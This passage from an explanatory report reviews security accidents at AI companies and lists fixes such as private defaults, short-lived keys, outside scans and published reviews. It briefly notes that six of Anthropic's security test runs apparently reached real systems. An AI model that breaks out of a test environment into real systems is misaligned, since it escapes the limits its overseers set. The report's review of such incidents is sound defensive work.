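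An unnamed official in the Trump administration argued that if a new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind. That inference is reasonable for Anthropic's business systems, but the test provides little evidence about the security of the model weights. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring, though a government could keep trying for months. The test is more worrying for research secrets, because messages about advanced models are likely to contain them.

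Yildirim also mentions a recent ethical hack that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and an accusation that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a restricted conference room. If the accusation is true, no check on websites or software releases would have helped.

### What would have prevented the accidents

Most of the accidents had simple fixes, and companies adopted some of them afterwards. Most of what is known about this comes from the companies themselves.

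| Practice | Cases it would have prevented or shortened | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Private by default | Anthropic's website, DeepSeek, Scale AI, Grok Build | Anthropic closed anonymous access to its content system; Scale AI switched off public sharing; SpaceXSI says its staff accounts start as private |
| Automated checks | ChatGPT bug, Claude Code source | OpenAI checks that data belongs to the user requesting it; Anthropic says it has improved its release automation |
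| Short-lived keys with narrow permissions | Microsoft, xAI | Microsoft recommends that storage links expire within an hour; no known change at xAI |
| Scans from outside | Microsoft, DeepSeek, xAI, shared conversations | Microsoft repaired its scanner and widened the check it supplies to GitHub |
| Published reviews | Repeated mistakes, such as the Claude Code leaks | OpenAI on the ChatGPT bug, Microsoft on its storage link, Anthropic on its 2026 test incidents |

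Private defaults are probably the most valuable of these, because they work even when everyone forgets to restrict access. A list of files to include protects software releases in the same way.

Short-lived keys also limit an exposure when nobody notices the mistake. A key that expired after 24 hours would have cut xAI's first exposure from about two months to a day at most. But somebody at Microsoft renewed an expired link for another thirty years, so the system also has to refuse such long renewals.

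Scanning from outside means looking at a company's systems as a stranger would. This takes no special tools for shared conversations. After the first incident in September 2025, an Anthropic employee could have searched Google every week for Claude's shared pages, and might have found the second batch before Reddit users did.

A good published review includes how often something went wrong as well as what happened. When Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 security test runs, it found that six had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. Nobody can calculate such a rate for website settings or software releases, because companies do not publish how many they checked. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that Anthropic was conducting a deeper analysis of those incidents and of a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic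 has publicly explained the March leaks in much less detail, mainly through short statements to journalists and Boris Cherny's posts about Claude Code.
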